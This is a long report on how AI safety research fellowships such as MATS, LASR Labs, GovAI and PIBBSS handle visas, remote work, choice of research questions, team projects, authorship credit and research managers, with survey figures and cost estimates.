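Another option is to hold the main phase in person and let fellows work remotely afterward. Before the 2024 MATS extension, 56% of the accepted fellows planned to work at LISA and about a third planned to work remotely. In the end, 45% worked at LISA, 45% worked remotely, and the rest worked at FAR Labs. The remote fellows mainly cited visas and personal reasons, and some who lived in the United States preferred working elsewhere in the country to working in the Berkeley office.

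Working remotely is probably less of a disadvantage during the extension, because nearly all of these fellows had already spent time with the cohort, and they had a project under way. But they could still lose touch with people. Feedback included a request for more ways to connect remote fellows, and MATS considered supporting them better in future. It now lets extension fellows work remotely if their mentor endorses it, though it strongly encourages them to choose Berkeley, London or Washington.

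### Visas and the right to work

Visas were one of the main reasons MATS based its 2024 extension in London. MATS said at the time that fellows could get a visa to do independent research there for up to six months, compared with the usual three in the United States. The extension ran from 1 April to 25 July, longer than the usual American limit. London also had the largest AI safety community outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and some fellows had mentors in nearby time zones.

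The three-month limit did not apply to everyone. An earlier version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from late 2025, described two routes into the United States. Citizens of countries in the Visa Waiver Program could stay for up to 90 days after an online application that took three days to process. Others could apply for a B-1 business visitor visa, which allowed stays of up to 180 days but could take much longer to approve. Even 180 days would have been too short to spend both phases of the 2024 program in Berkeley, since together they covered 200 days.

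MATS now provides J-1 exchange visas for fellows from abroad who come to Berkeley. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, hosts J-1 research scholars for between three weeks and five years. Other J-1 categories have different limits, so an organizer has to find out which category fits the fellowship and who can act as visa sponsor.

A J-1 visa rules out part-time participation at MATS in Berkeley and can also limit where a fellow works. Berkeley Lab, for example, requires its own J-1 visitors to be on site at least three days out of five and doesn't permit fully remote work. A fellow on a J-1 may therefore be unable to switch to fully remote work.

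Constellation supports J-1 visas for Astra fellows and can also take students who already hold an F-1 visa. These students can get work permission through CPT or OPT, with approval from a university official. GovAI sponsors three-month temporary work visas for Britain, which cover the fellowship but not a longer stay.

Anthropic, by contrast, sponsored no visas for the May and July 2026 cohorts of its Fellows Program and required fellows to have permission to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada. Fellows could work remotely, but only from one of those countries. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* described the same work-permission requirement in mid-2026. The company's two new fellowships are stricter and require permission to work in the United States.

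| Program | Usual place | Remote work | Visa help |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | Berkeley or London | Case by case | J-1 for Berkeley; none for London |
| Astra | Berkeley, with LISA for fellows based in Britain | In rare cases | J-1, or CPT and OPT for students on an F-1 |
| GovAI, winter 2027 | London | In person expected | Three-month temporary work visa |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | Berkeley or London | Within the US, Britain or Canada | None |
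| Anthropic's two new fellowships, January 2027 | San Francisco | In some cases, within the US | None |

A remote option doesn't necessarily open a program to applicants worldwide. Under Anthropic's rule, a strong applicant in India with no right to work in any of the three countries can't join the Fellows Program, even remotely. The same person could apply to MATS and receive a J-1 visa. In this case, sponsorship widens the applicant pool more than remote work does, though the organizer has to handle the paperwork and the risk of delay.

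Visa delays are a serious problem for a program with a fixed start date. MATS sends its winter offers in early to mid-November, nine to eleven weeks before the program begins on 19 January. Berkeley Lab allows one month for its own processing and says the visa itself may take anywhere from a week to several months. With the same month of processing, a fellow who received an offer in mid-November would have about five weeks left to get the visa, and some fellows would miss the first day. The fees are minor by comparison. Berkeley Lab lists $180 for registration and usually about $190 for the application.

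An organizer can reduce the risk by sending offers earlier, at least to people who need visas. Asking selected applicants about their nationality and current residence before sending offers would show which cases are urgent. GovAI warns fellows who need a visa that they will have to stay for some time in the country where they apply. Anyone who expects to travel during that time needs to know this in advance.

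If a fellow can't get an American visa, MATS says it can probably accommodate them in its London office, but it doesn't help with British visas. This option works well for British citizens and others who can arrange permission to be in Britain. Fellows who would need sponsorship in both countries would have to start late, work remotely if their mentor agrees, or defer to a later cohort.

These descriptions come from host organizations, whose procedures differ. Governments also change their rules, sometimes between cohorts. Before promising a start date, a new organizer should check official US or UK guidance for each fellow's situation and preferably ask an immigration lawyer.

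Visa problems can continue after the fellowship ends. In the closing survey of the 2024 MATS extension, between 30% and 50% of respondents raised concerns about visas or geography, including the shortage of opportunities outside the Bay Area, the difficulty of getting American visas, and the lack of local research communities in places such as India. A fellow can spend three months making contacts in Berkeley and then have no right to work there. A program that aims to place fellows in jobs should find out early where each of them can legally work, and introduce them to employers in those places before the program ends.

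## Who chooses the research question

A fellow's mentor can assign a research question, offer a list to choose from, or work one out with the fellow. Some fellows bring their own question and look for someone to supervise it. MATS uses all of these arrangements because it leaves the choice largely to individual mentors.

### From assigned questions to self-chosen ones

Even mentors who assign the question usually leave the fellow much to decide. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction but offer "significant tactical freedom". The mentors of another stream set a broad direction within the study of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers, but hadn't settled on the exact project when they advertised. An applicant could therefore accept an assigned project without knowing what it would be. Redwood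 Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, assigns projects to its MATS fellows by default but is open to other proposals.

Programs where fellows help with a mentor's own work often have them choose from a list of projects. SPAR publishes its mentors' projects and asks people to apply to the ones that interest them, so fellows have chosen a question before the program starts. LASR Labs teams also choose from a set of proposed projects, which one past participant called "promising and well-scoped" in a comment the program used in its advertising.

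AI Safety Camp checks each question before anyone joins the team. A would-be project lead submits an idea, and the organizers help turn it into a plan. The lead then reviews applications and picks the team. Leads of research projects need some research experience, such as a year of a doctorate or a completed fellowship. AI Safety Camp asks whether a remote team could finish the project in three months and suggests a smaller goal if the plan is very ambitious. It rejects projects that it thinks would advance AI capabilities more than safety.

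Rocket and colleagues found that in winter 2023–24, MATS mentors most often "shaped" their fellows' projects, while some assigned topics or presented a list. "Shaping" could mean anything from a few suggestions to a complete rewrite, so it's unclear who usually had the original idea. A mentoring team from New York University told applicants that each mentor would probably lead a separate project. Fellows could choose one of these at the start or propose their own if it matched the mentor's interests.

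PIBBSS also expects fellows and mentors to develop projects together, which makes sense when the fellow knows neuroscience or evolutionary biology and the mentor knows AI safety. Nora and Dusan, who ran the 2023 program, quote a mentor who had only a "general excitement" about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The fellow developed several project ideas from this interest, then chose one of the most promising and carried it out.

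Among the larger programs, GovAI's Research Track gives fellows the most freedom to choose their question. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring AI governance, then settle on a proposal with their supervisor's input. GovAI looks for applicants who can prioritize between research directions and judge which are feasible. GovAI says some of its winter 2026 fellows took up entirely new subjects, while others extended earlier work. The second group presumably needed less time to find a question.

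Some MATS fellows have similar freedom. One biosecurity mentor gives them "wide latitude" to choose a project, as long as the mentor agrees that it is useful and viable. A *Strategy and Forecasting* mentor will talk through a fellow's ideas or provide a list. In 2025, people could also apply to MATS with their own research proposals, though MATS warned that this route would probably be more selective than applying to a mentor.

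GovAI has moved its Applied Track in the opposite direction. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited fellows to carry out projects of their choice, with two weeks to explore and ten to do the work. For winter 2027, GovAI instead offers projects that it or its partners pitch. The change may have been gradual, since partners including the UK's AI Security Institute had already submitted projects for summer 2026. GovAI will use the same split in summer 2027, with pitched projects on the Applied Track and self-chosen ones on the Research Track.

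GovAI doesn't explain the change, but a plausible reason is that a partner that supplies a project wants the result and might later hire the fellow who produces it. Such projects are especially useful to fellows who want jobs in operations or communications, where employers usually decide what needs doing.

### What fellows thought of hands-off mentors

One fellow in the winter 2023–24 MATS program had a mentor who knew the project only at a high level. The fellow thought this was "great for intellectual freedom and exploration" but would have liked the mentor to be more involved. A research manager, another fellow and conversations with the rest of the cohort made up for some of the missing guidance.

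Another fellow had two mentors. One wanted the fellow to write code without thinking about the larger question, and the other left the direction "quite open ended", so the fellow worked mostly alone. The fellow rated mentorship as only a small part of the program's value.

One fellow who rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the program credited the mentor's consistently good advice about research directions, and expected to have done far less valuable work without it. Another praised a mentor who set an ambitious agenda but kept encouraging the team to contribute ideas. Rocket and colleagues chose these comments as representative, but don't report how satisfaction varied with how fellows got their research questions.

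A mentor can choose the question and then be hands-off. One MATS mentor offers about five projects that seem important and tractable, then expects fellows to take full responsibility for the work and ask for advice when they need it. The mentor also considers fellows' own ideas if they are well argued and fit the mentor's interests. Choosing the question seems like a good use of a busy mentor's time, because a bad question can waste the whole program, while a fellow can usually recover from a badly designed experiment. The riskiest arrangement is one where a newcomer chooses the question and the mentor rarely reviews it.

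### Weeks spent looking for a question

If fellows in the example program spend three weeks finding and scoping a question, they use a quarter of the 12-week main phase. Across 30 fellows, this comes to 3,600 of the 14,400 hours. Several programs keep the search shorter or finish it before the start:

| Program | Source of the question | Time for choosing | Share of the main phase |
|---|---|---|---|
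| SPAR | Mentors' listed projects | During the application | None |
| AI Safety Camp | Project leads' plans | During the application | None |
| LASR Labs | List of proposed projects | 1 week of 13 | 8% |
| MATS, Anthropic stream | Projects pitched at the start | About 1 week of 10 | 10% |
| GovAI, Research Track | Fellow, with a supervisor's input | 2 weeks of 12 | 17% |
| Example program | Fellow | 3 weeks of 12 | 25% |

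If the example program's mentors prepare projects in advance and fellows take one week to choose, the fellows gain 2,400 hours for research, but the mentors have more work. At eight hours per project, the ten mentors spend a total of 240 hours if each prepares three projects. If each prepares five, so that their three fellows have a real choice, the total is 400 hours, more than the 360 they spend in weekly individual meetings. The eight hours are a guess, and mentors with a backlog of ideas would need less time. Mentors can also do this work before the fellows arrive.

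Fellows can learn more from trying a project than from reading its description. In the Anthropic stream at MATS, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to test the projects before they submit preferences, and they receive assignments in the second week. A theory mentor at MATS also lets fellows work on a few problems before they choose.

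Another option is for fellows to search for a question before the main phase. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors for MATS, ended his winter 2023–24 training with a two-week research sprint in pairs. The pairs he accepted continued the same projects in Berkeley, so they arrived with questions they had already tested. However, only 10 of the 30 trainees went on to the main phase, so most didn't get to continue their projects there.

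In some fields, even a ready-made agenda doesn't save much time. Dovetail's fellows worked within one person's research agenda in agent foundations but needed most of three months to learn the background, according to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. By then they had written explanations of existing ideas and two posts with small original results, but no papers. The organizer extended the fellowship by four months. Empirical projects can move faster, since a fellow can often train a small model, run an experiment and analyze the result within three months.

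### A mentor's interest and attention

Mentors have a practical reason to prefer questions from their own agenda. In the winter 2023–24 survey by Rocket and colleagues, 95% of mentors said that time spent on an additional fellow would have been taken from their own projects. If the fellow's work advances one of those projects, the mentor gets some of that time back. One mentor said the biggest effect of taking part was completing a project on benchmarking interpretability methods that nobody would otherwise have done.

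Dovetail's organizer turned down applicants whose interests were too far from the research agenda, then let the four fellows work on whatever interested them most within it. They chose four different projects, so they collaborated less, and the organizer found it harder to follow their work and was less useful to them. The organizer later thought some fellows would have been equally happy with projects more closely related to each other's. Asking each fellow for a second and third choice might have revealed this at the start.

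The organizer also struggled to keep up with four technical projects when the ideas were the organizer's own, so assigning the questions would not have solved the whole problem. A mentor with several fellows may therefore need to limit how much their questions differ, whoever proposes them.

In 2023, PIBBSS let a handful of its 18 fellows pursue their own research without a mentor. The organizers, Nora and Dusan, allowed this only when they were excited about the proposed direction and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. They concluded that the arrangement essentially worked and could ease the shortage of mentors. This is their own judgment of a few people they had picked for their independence, from a cohort of mostly late-stage doctoral students and postdocs.

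The previous year's program suggests that programs should not give beginners the same freedom. PIBBSS found that fellows with little research experience had a harder time in 2022 and would have benefited from more structure. It became less likely to accept people without graduate-level experience and considered separate programs with better-scoped projects for people at other career stages.

PIBBSS also noticed that fellows' academic or professional incentives could influence their choice of topic and intended output. A doctoral student may pick a question that will fit into a thesis over one that matters more for AI safety. Organizers who let fellows choose the question should ask what else fellows need from the project.

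### Practice in judging questions and the risk of dead ends

Fellows who always get their research questions from someone else have less practice choosing them, a skill they will need to lead research. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows to rate their own research taste out of 10. A rating of 3 meant that a researcher is often unsure when to abandon a direction. A 5 meant that they can tell when they are stuck but may not find a better direction, and an 8 meant that they can typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently.

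The fellows' ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points during the program. Since mentors usually shaped the projects, this suggests that fellows can improve without complete freedom. But the fellows were rating themselves, and Rocket and colleagues don't compare those who chose their questions with those who were assigned them. Even on an assigned project, a fellow practices deciding which experiments to run and when to stop.

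Fellows who choose their own research questions can lose more time when a question turns out to be a dead end. Suppose a fellow in the example program spends three weeks scoping a question, discovers at the end of week six that it can't work, and takes another three weeks to find a replacement. That fellow has three weeks left, while one who can choose again from a mentor's list within a week has five. An experienced mentor is also more likely to recognize an idea that others have tried without success.

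Mentors can also be wrong, and one mentor's mistake may affect several fellows. If every question comes from ten mentors' agendas, the variety of the research depends on which ten people the organizer recruited. Letting fellows make a counterproposal in the first week or two is an easy safeguard, provided the mentor is really willing to accept one.

### Sydney's program without assured mentors

The organizer of the first Sydney AI Safety Fellowship had to advertise it before knowing who would mentor. The organizer had heard that mentorship was crucial for developing researchers, so they decided to offer mostly non-research projects and accept research projects only from people with proven research experience. Suggested projects included planning a retreat or conference, improving wiki entries on AI safety, and volunteering for an established researcher. People could also join while doing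 research under a mentor they had already found.

The organizer was most excited about having two people study the AI safety community in Australia and New Zealand and work out how to improve it, and had called this the top priority. Several applicants listed the project on their forms mostly for that reason, without any particular enthusiasm for it or relevant experience. Mentors who circulate a list of projects could run into the same problem if they reveal their favorite before fellows have stated a preference.

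Most of the fellows worked on career planning, which wasn't on the list. But two of them had just finished their honours years and were about to begin doctorates, and the organizer thought preparing for those mattered more than a short research project. The organizer later planned to ask anyone doing this kind of planning to write down their key questions at the start, post an update halfway through and finish with a short document, so that others could see where they needed help.

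The program did find good mentors in the end, and the organizer concluded that it could probably have accepted more junior people.

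## Individual projects or team projects

LASR Labs gives each research question to a team of three or four fellows, while MATS usually gives every fellow a separate project. The choice affects how much mentor time a program needs and what each fellow can claim to have done.

### How LASR and MATS arrange the work

LASR distinguishes itself from programs built around individual mentorship mainly by what the mentor is responsible for. A LASR mentor supervises one paper that the whole team works on, and LASR's staff help manage the project.

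Fellows at LASR Labs join a team because they like its project. The 2024 cohort chose from about 12 proposals, and LASR Labs reported that everyone in the previous cohort had joined one of their top-rated projects. Reading groups, pair programming and career coaching were optional in 2024, and only the help with accountability was compulsory. LASR Labs recommends the program to people who like working in a team "with an emphasis on group accountability". A fellow who falls behind holds up two or three teammates, who will probably notice before the mentor does.

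LASR took this model from its predecessor, AI Safety Hub Labs. In 2023, AI Safety Hub (2023) ran five projects with 22 participants, in teams of four or five. Participants worked unpaid for 12 weeks, either part-time or full-time, and each team aimed to write a preprint, a paper released before peer review.

MATS mentors are responsible for fellows more than for a paper. Each fellow must write a research plan, even if several share a mentor. But some mentors form teams. The New York University mentors planned a small team for each project, with a weekly one-hour meeting, occasional individual meetings and sessions for the whole stream.

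Neel Nanda chose which trainees to accept mainly based on a research sprint they did in pairs, after three weeks that included a lot of pair programming. The pairs he accepted therefore knew they could work together, whereas LASR forms its teams after a week spent mostly on assessing projects.

Team size varies more in the part-time programs. For autumn 2025, SPAR expected to accept over 200 fellows for more than 80 projects, or about two and a half per project. One edition of AI Safety Camp had 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes an earlier team with a lead and eleven other members. The team took on six main projects, or one for every two people, so it was probably closer to a small research group than to a LASR team.

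### Mentor hours per project

The median MATS fellow gets two hours of mentor time a week. If the example program gave each project that much, its mentors would need a total of 60 hours a week for 30 individual projects, or 20 hours if the fellows worked in ten teams of three.

| Arrangement | Mentor hours a week | Average per mentor | Total over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 individual projects, 2 hours each | 60 | 6 | 720 |
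| 15 pairs, 2 hours each | 30 | 3 | 360 |
| 10 teams of three, 2 hours each | 20 | 2 | 240 |
| 10 teams of three, 2 hours each, plus half an hour alone with every fellow | 35 | 3.5 | 420 |

Shared projects save the most time for mentors with many fellows. If each project took two hours a week, individual projects for Nanda's ten fellows would have taken 20 hours of his time a week, while projects for five pairs would have taken 10. A fifth of the MATS mentors told Rocket and colleagues that another fellow would have taken time from their existing fellows, so a shared project could be the only way for these mentors to take on more people without neglecting someone.

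But team members get less individual attention. If a mentor meets with fellows for two hours a week, a fellow working alone gets all of that time, while each member of a three-person team gets 40 minutes if they split it equally. Team members also learn something from listening to the rest of the meeting, particularly if they are all stuck on the same problem. But a quiet fellow may get much less than 40 minutes, and the mentor may not find out what that person doesn't understand.

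Two hours may also be too little for a team, because three people produce more results in a week than one person does, and the mentor has to read them. At three hours per team, the weekly total would rise from 20 hours to 30, still half of what individual projects take.

Fellows on a team also have to coordinate with each other. If every team in the example program meets for half an hour each working day, the meetings take 900 fellow hours over 12 weeks, about 6% of the fellows' time. Team projects save the mentors 480 hours compared with individual projects, which makes the meetings worthwhile if mentors are the scarcest resource, as they usually are.

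Coordination gets harder as teams grow. A team of three has three working relationships, a team of four has six, and a team of five has ten. This is a reason to prefer teams of two or three unless the project has clearly separate parts.

One MATS mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after fellows gave feedback through their research manager. The mentor thought the research manager's help had improved meetings with fellows by 25–50%. The half-hour individual meetings in the table's last row are a compromise that lets a mentor check each fellow's understanding and lets fellows raise problems they wouldn't mention in front of the team.

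### Faster progress and learning from teammates

One LASR fellow wrote that teamwork "allows for faster progress on our research", and another reported learning a lot from talented collaborators and a very hands-on supervisor. LASR Labs chose these comments for an advertisement, and neither fellow had done the same project alone for comparison. The second fellow also gave the supervisor part of the credit.

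Some projects would go faster with more people because members can work on separate parts at once. One of the 2023 teams at AI Safety Hub compared 17 ways of formalizing a task for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. This gives 136 pairs of formalisms to compare, which several people can divide among themselves. Another team studied deception in language models in two settings, testing whether models' apparent beliefs were consistent in one and training models on feedback from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes in the other. Members of such a team can build different experiments at the same time.

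Projects that depend on finding one definition or one proof are hard to divide. Three people working together may spend most of their time explaining half-formed ideas to each other. A second person can still be very useful as a critic. This may be part of why governance and theory programs more often have fellows work individually, though a policy report with a chapter on each country would suit a team.

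Teammates can also teach each other, but a deadline makes this less likely. Suppose a team has an experienced software engineer and a philosophy student. The fastest way to finish the paper is for the engineer to write all the code and the student to write the introduction, but then both spend 12 weeks practicing skills they already had. If the program is meant to train researchers, the mentor should sometimes give a task to the person who will do it more slowly and have the expert review the result.

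Teams may matter most when mentors have little time. In interviews, AI Safety Camp participants said they liked working in groups, but mentors were often too busy to do much more than give occasional advice and comment on the final report. The participants made most of the decisions, and someone working alone would have had no teammates to discuss them with.

### Who gets the credit

On most machine-learning papers, the first author is the person who contributed most. Thirty fellows working individually could each produce a first-author paper, while ten teams of three would have only ten first authors unless teammates share the position. But fellows working individually are more likely to finish with no paper. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the individual projects and all of the team projects led to papers. With individual projects, 15 fellows would have a first-author paper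 and 15 would have nothing published. With team projects, all 30 would be authors, but 20 would not be first authors. Which result is better depends on what the fellows need.

Rocket and colleagues asked MATS mentors what their fellows would be likely to achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors thought 43 of 56 fellows could write a first-author paper at a top conference, but only 23 could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI company. At least 20 fellows could therefore, in their mentors' opinion, write such a paper but not get such an offer. These are forecasts by people who liked their fellows' work, but they suggest that organizers shouldn't treat first authorship as a guarantee of employment.

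Programs often publish little about who did what on a team. AI Safety Camp (2025) generally names the project lead first in its list of projects from early 2025, but this doesn't distinguish between the other members. AI Safety Hub listed each team's participants without describing their roles. SPAR advertises in *Research program for AI risks* that most projects lead to papers or preprints with fellows as co-authors, but co-authorship could mean anything from running the main experiment to checking a dataset.

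An employer who sees a paper by four fellows can't tell whether any one of them could have done the work alone. This matters most for fellows who want to do independent research or lead a project straight after the program. It probably matters less for the people LASR recruits, who want to join technical teams within a year. Their future colleagues will want to know whether they can share code, accept criticism and finish their part on time, and a solo project is weak evidence of that.

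Sharing a paper with teammates doesn't necessarily hurt a participant's career. Felix Hofstätter was one of five participants on AI Safety Hub's deception project in 2023, and LASR Labs now lists him as a supervisor who works at Apollo Research. He is one successful example among 22 participants, so his career shows only that this outcome is possible.

Teams can make individual contributions clearer with little extra work. They can agree in the first two weeks how to decide author order, then review the decision before submission, when they know who did the work. A short contribution statement in the paper can record who designed the experiments, wrote the code and analyzed the results, and the mentor can include the same details in a reference. Having each fellow lead one experiment from design to write-up also helps, because the fellow can then explain every decision in an interview.

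### Uneven effort and conflict

On some teams, members commit to different hours from the start. SPAR allows 5 to 20 hours a week, so one team member could work four times as many hours as another. But SPAR mentors choose their own fellows and set participation requirements, so they can ask everyone on a project for the same minimum. AI Safety Hub's 2023 program also allowed both part-time and full-time work. Mixed hours can work if the team divides tasks accordingly and agrees beforehand how this affects credit.

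A fellow who promised 40 hours a week and does 15 is harder to deal with on a team. In an individual project, that fellow mainly harms their own work. On a team, the others have to do the missing work or submit a weaker paper. Group accountability may prevent the problem, because people don't like letting colleagues down, but it may also lead the most conscientious member to work evenings to cover for someone else. A mentor who sees only the team's combined results could miss the imbalance for weeks.

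Public accounts of conflict in these programs are rare and short. One fellow in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort said that a research manager had helped "resolve major issues with group dynamics". Another praised a mentor for handling team dynamics well. Neither described what had gone wrong. Fellows could also go to a MATS community manager about conflicts with each other or with mentors. Conflict occurs often enough for MATS to prepare for it, but these accounts don't show whether teams have more of it than individual fellows who share an office.

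The comments from fellows in LASR's calls for applications are all positive, as one would expect. The calls also don't explain how a team should settle a dispute or decide the order of authors, so applicants who care about either should ask before accepting a place.

Fellows may hesitate to report a teammate to their mentor. Rocket and colleagues note that fellows can be reluctant to reveal problems to mentors who will evaluate them for further places in the program, and sometimes for grants. Complaining about a teammate is riskier still, since the mentor may decide that the fellow complaining is the difficult one. Every team therefore needs someone other than the mentor to talk to, preferably a staff member who has no say in the evaluation.

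Organizers should also decide in advance when a team can split. In a 12-week program, a team that separates in week three can still finish two smaller projects. By week nine, the team should probably divide the remaining sections of the paper and work on them separately. Pairs are more fragile than larger teams because they have no third person to mediate a serious disagreement, and if one member leaves, the other is left with the whole project.

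### What the publication figures measure

LASR's publication record is impressive, but all the figures come from the program and its predecessor, and they count different things. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, which appear in the table, are leading machine-learning conferences. Workshops are smaller events held alongside them, and it is usually easier to get a paper into a workshop than into the main conference.

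| Cohort or period | What the program reports |
|---|---|
| 2023, as AI Safety Hub Labs | Workshops or conferences accepted papers from four of five teams |
| 2024 | All teams submitted papers to workshops or conferences |
| Spring 2025 | NeurIPS accepted 50% of the papers |
| Recent highlights | Three papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, one of them chosen for a talk, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop |

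The 2024 figure shows that every team finished and submitted something, which LASR requires anyway. It doesn't measure how good the papers were. The spring 2025 result is much stronger evidence of quality, but the cohort was small. If it produced all three of the main-conference papers, and these were its only NeurIPS acceptances, it had six papers in total, and one more rejection would have cut the rate from 50% to 33%.

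None of these figures isolates the effect of working in a team. LASR also selects applicants with a skills assessment and an interview, prepares projects before fellows arrive, recruits mentors from places such as Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and makes the paper the purpose of the program. Under the same conditions, these fellows might have published just as much working alone. To find out, an organizer would have to assign similar fellows at random to teams or individual projects, with the same mentors and deadlines.

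Other outcomes are also similar for the two models. LASR's 2024 fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the program 9.25 out of 10 on average, and the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort averaged 9.2.

Results also differ greatly among programs that use teams. LASR reports that 90% of its alumni are in the field, while Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5–10% of the camp's participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The measures are different, and the camp's organizers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, whose directors had taken part in the camp. Team format doesn't explain the gap, since both programs use it. The camp is part-time and takes far more people, many of whom are still finding out whether the field suits them.

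Comparisons between programs also depend on whether a publication rate counts papers or fellows. If teams of three or four get half of their papers into NeurIPS, half of the fellows can list a NeurIPS paper (assuming equal team sizes), but the program has only one accepted paper for every six to eight fellows. A program with individual projects would match that ratio if only 13–17% of its fellows had a paper accepted.

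## Research managers and other support staff

According to Rocket, Gil and colleagues, many MATS mentors have only one or two hours a week to talk with fellows, and spend that time on the technical side of the research. A research manager handles much of the rest, such as planning, deadlines, obstacles and the fellow's next job.

*About my Job*, by a research manager who worked for MATS in London in 2025, describes a typical week. The manager meets each fellow alone for about 30 minutes. They discuss progress and wellbeing, look for weaknesses in the next experiments, set goals for the week and work out what the fellow needs from the mentor. The manager spends about another hour per fellow reading drafts, preparing notes for the mentor, commenting on job and grant applications, and dealing with logistical problems. Some weeks take much more time than others.

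At an hour and a half of staff time per fellow each week, the 30 fellows in the example program would need 45 hours a week, or 540 over 12 weeks. The half-hour meetings account for only 180 of those hours, so an organizer who plans for meetings alone would hire a third of the staff needed.

ERA's managers gave some fellows far more time than this in 2023. Räuker and Futerman, who worked on the program, report in the series *Insights of an ERA* that managers spent an hour a week meeting with each fellow and half an hour preparing. Managers spent up to three more hours a week giving feedback on drafts, discussing ideas and careers, chatting in the office and messaging. They also spent two to five hours on each fellow's proposal, mostly before the program began, and helped find the fellow a mentor.

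### How managers differ from mentors and coaches

ERA's mentors discussed the subject matter with fellows and commented on their research. Research managers tracked progress, helped with bottlenecks and tried to improve communication between fellow and mentor. A coach, by contrast, works on the fellow's habits and plans and usually has no contact with the mentor.

Suppose a fellow has put off an important experiment for two weeks. The mentor can judge whether the experiment is worth running. A coach might help the fellow understand why they keep avoiding it. A research manager would check for practical obstacles, agree on a date for the experiment, and perhaps tell the mentor that the fellow seems unsure about the design.

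Managers combine these roles in different proportions. MATS managers have described their strengths by dividing 15 points among four skills. *About my Job* reports one manager's split as six for people management, four for research supervision, three for project management and two for life coaching, and colleagues divided theirs very differently. Two fellows in the same program may therefore get different kinds of help.

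The author found that a manager can often contribute without a deep technical understanding of the project, by asking about priorities, collaboration and the fellow's doubts. But a manager also has to be willing to disagree, because a fellow who gets plenty of support and little criticism early on may spend weeks on experiments that can't answer their research question.

### From optional coaching to weekly check-ins

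In summer 2023, MATS offered coaching called Scholar Support to anyone who booked it. Its five coaches helped with research strategy, productivity, career plans and communication. Of the 60 fellows, 49 booked at least one meeting, and 35 of those came back. The coaches held 197 meetings totaling 160 hours, and ten fellows used half of that time.

The coaches didn't share what they heard with mentors, so fellows could discuss problems they might hide from someone who evaluates them. But this meant mentors didn't benefit from what the coaches learned, and coaches could miss changes in a mentor's goals. Rocket and colleagues came to think the drawbacks of strict confidentiality might be too great.

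That autumn, MATS tried another approach during the extension phase with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of them and asked four questions:

- How is your project going?
- What are your main bottlenecks?
- Has your use of compute, or your need for it, changed?
- Do you have any feedback for Ethan?

The staff member condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez, who said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. He wished the arrangement had started sooner.

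Because the same person met all of Perez's fellows, shared problems were easier to notice than under Scholar Support, where two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches. If three fellows each say they don't know which result matters most, a manager who hears all three can tell the mentor that the stream's priorities are unclear, whereas three separate coaches would probably conclude that each fellow was bad at prioritizing.

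MATS made research management its main form of individual support in winter 2023–24. One mentor in that cohort valued the manager as a check on anything a fellow "doesn't say directly to me". This might worry fellows, but MATS had planned to share information only with their consent, and *About my Job* describes removing anything sensitive from the notes before mentors see them. Organizers using this model should tell fellows at the first meeting what the mentor will read.

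### What fellows and mentors thought it was worth

To put a value on research management, MATS asked fellows what size of grant would, in hindsight, have been just as good as all their individual meetings with a manager. Someone who answered $1,000 would have preferred the meetings to a $900 grant, but would have taken a $1,100 grant over the meetings. MATS also asked mentors the same question, which came from Lynette Bye's 2020 review of her own coaching.

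The answers are easy to add up and compare with costs, but they depend on what money and time are worth to the person answering. Suppose two fellows each gain ten productive hours. A student who values an hour at $20 would answer $200, while an engineer who values it at $100 would answer $1,000.

Rocket and colleagues report the following results for winter 2023–24. The net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend something, minus the percentage who answer 6 or below.

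| Measure | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it, average | 7.9/10 | 7.7/10 |
| Net promoter score | +23 | +7 |
| Grant equivalent, median | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Grant equivalent, average | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Grant equivalent, total | $95,810 | $88,000 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained, average | 21 | 8.9 |
| Productive hours gained, total | 1,200 | 130 |
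| Extra work accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Extra work accomplished, average | 14% | 12% |

Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 56 fellows and 15 mentors answered the grant question. Mentors gained fewer hours than fellows but gave much higher dollar values. Rocket and colleagues suggest that mentors may have better-paid jobs or value their own productivity more. Comparing the two dollar totals is therefore a poor way to judge who benefited more.

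The estimates of hours and of work accomplished are also hard to reconcile. Ten hours is 2.5% of a 400-hour program, but the median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more. A manager can help fellows use their existing hours better, for example by persuading them to drop a bad plan, which would explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from guesswork, since nobody can observe how the same ten weeks would have gone without a manager.

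Most fellows liked research management but didn't consider it central to the program. The median fellow rated it as a small part of the program's value, and mentorship as a significant part. One fellow who called research management a small part still found it surprisingly useful and wished they had had a manager during their doctorate. Among those who considered it a significant part, one said their manager helped them avoid worse burnout, and another said theirs helped shape their career.

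MATS also asked fellows how much of this help their mentor could have provided in the same amount of time, and whether the mentor would have agreed to. Four fellows (about 7%) thought their mentor would probably or certainly have supported them better. For them, the manager may have made things worse by taking over conversations they would otherwise have had with their mentor.

All the mentors who answered the same questions said they could have provided some of the research manager's value themselves, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. Another 36% said they probably would have, and 7% were almost certain they would have. For the mentors who would have spent the time, a manager's main benefit may have been to free them for technical advice or their own research.

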